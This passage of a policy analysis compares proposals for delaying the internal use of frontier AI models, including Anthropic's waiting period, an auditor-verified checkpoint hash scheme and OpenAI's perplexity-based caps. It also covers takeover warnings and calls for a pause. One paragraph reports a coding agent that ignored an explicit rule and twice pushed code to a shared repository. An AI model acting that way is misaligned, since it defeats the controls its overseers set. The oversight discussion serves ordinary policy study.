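Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Fourteen days is enough for about one full METR evaluation, with little time left to act on the results. A 60-day wait would allow time to fix problems and test again.

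The length of the waiting period matters less than what happens when it ends. If the agency does nothing, the company may start using the model on day 61 or day 91, regardless of what anyone has found. An agency that is understaffed or under political pressure could let every waiting period lapse. A stricter law would keep the model out of capability research until the agency approved it. That would protect the public better against a passive agency, but a slow agency could then hold up safe models indefinitely.

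### How much time the wait would buy

Amodei argued in September that slowing down by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. His waiting period would probably slow development by much less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

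The delay is 2.6 times as long as the wait in the 14-day case and 2.1 times in the 60-day case. At the lower ratio, a delay of one year would require a wait of about 174 days, and more if the ratio keeps falling. These figures come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed. If a new system were far better at research than its predecessor, the company would lose more progress by keeping it idle. The wait also gives people time to examine a system before it shapes the next one, which is useful even if it delays superintelligence by only four months.

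Outsiders would need a way to know that a company was waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can see when the 14-day wait begins or what the model does during it. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt as safety research. The developer became convinced that only rules built into software are reliable after his coding agent ignored a rule written in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared repository. Anthropic could likewise use software to block a new model's access to capability projects until the wait ended, and its embedded evaluators could check the block.

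annawang (2026) proposes a more detailed design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would save a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights during or after training, and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of those exact weights. For a set number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature might start with 10 days and raise the figure to 90. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

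The developer could continue training during the wait. Annawang rejects a ban on training because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints, and because algorithms would keep improving during the ban and allow a larger jump afterwards. The hash fixes the date the wait starts, so the developer cannot change it. But it doesn't show how the developer uses the weights, so somebody would still have to inspect the developer's internal records.

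A law could also reward companies for complying. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds for the automation of AI research. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing models. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. In the opening example, an incentive worth more than 6.1 would have the same effect on the company as a penalty of that size, but would give it less reason to hide a bad test result.

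### The statement by Altman and Brockman

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

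| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | A new model's use in building its successors, and training or deployment past set thresholds | How far superintelligence may exceed people |
| Measure | Capability thresholds that an agency would set | Perplexity, together with other evaluations |
| Condition for going further | The end of the wait, or safety improvements that match the new abilities | Proof of adequate safeguards, with the first threshold focused on whether people can monitor the model |
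| Who decides | Congress and a qualified agency | The companies, by agreement |
| If a company breaks the rule | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | Not stated |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that consistently gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and has agreed to publish its own results. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that results are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal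 code.

Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. It lacks the details that would make an agreement hold. OpenAI complains that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards. Yet its own plan names nobody to check compliance. In the earlier two-developer example, each company expects 2.87 if both wait and 3.70 if it breaks the agreement while the other waits. A penalty of more than 0.83 would remove that temptation if somebody could detect the breach and impose the penalty.

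A company can also include an exception for competitors when it promises to limit its own speed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because having a close rival is not enough to trigger it. But the company would presumably judge its rival's caution itself, at the time when it most wanted to continue.

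### Objections from industry and from supporters of a halt

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The objection about officials is sound, because they too can change their minds under pressure. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, which would remain in place if a federal agency weakened its own.

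The charge that incumbents would write the rules is not new. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, and that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while people are debating AI rules openly. Rules that cover only frontier companies also impose costs on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Those costs could still protect the incumbents if they deterred a smaller company from reaching the frontier.

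People who want a full halt think the proposal demands too little. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right about the timing, a four-month delay is valuable but far from sufficient. His pause would end when the evidence was good enough rather than on a set date, so it would need a judge who could resist growing pressure to declare success.

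Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the dispute is mainly about whether governments can reach and enforce such an agreement; otherwise, it is about whether companies can make AI safe while they continue to build it. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can do this, or of how he would discover he was wrong and then actually stop, as he has promised.
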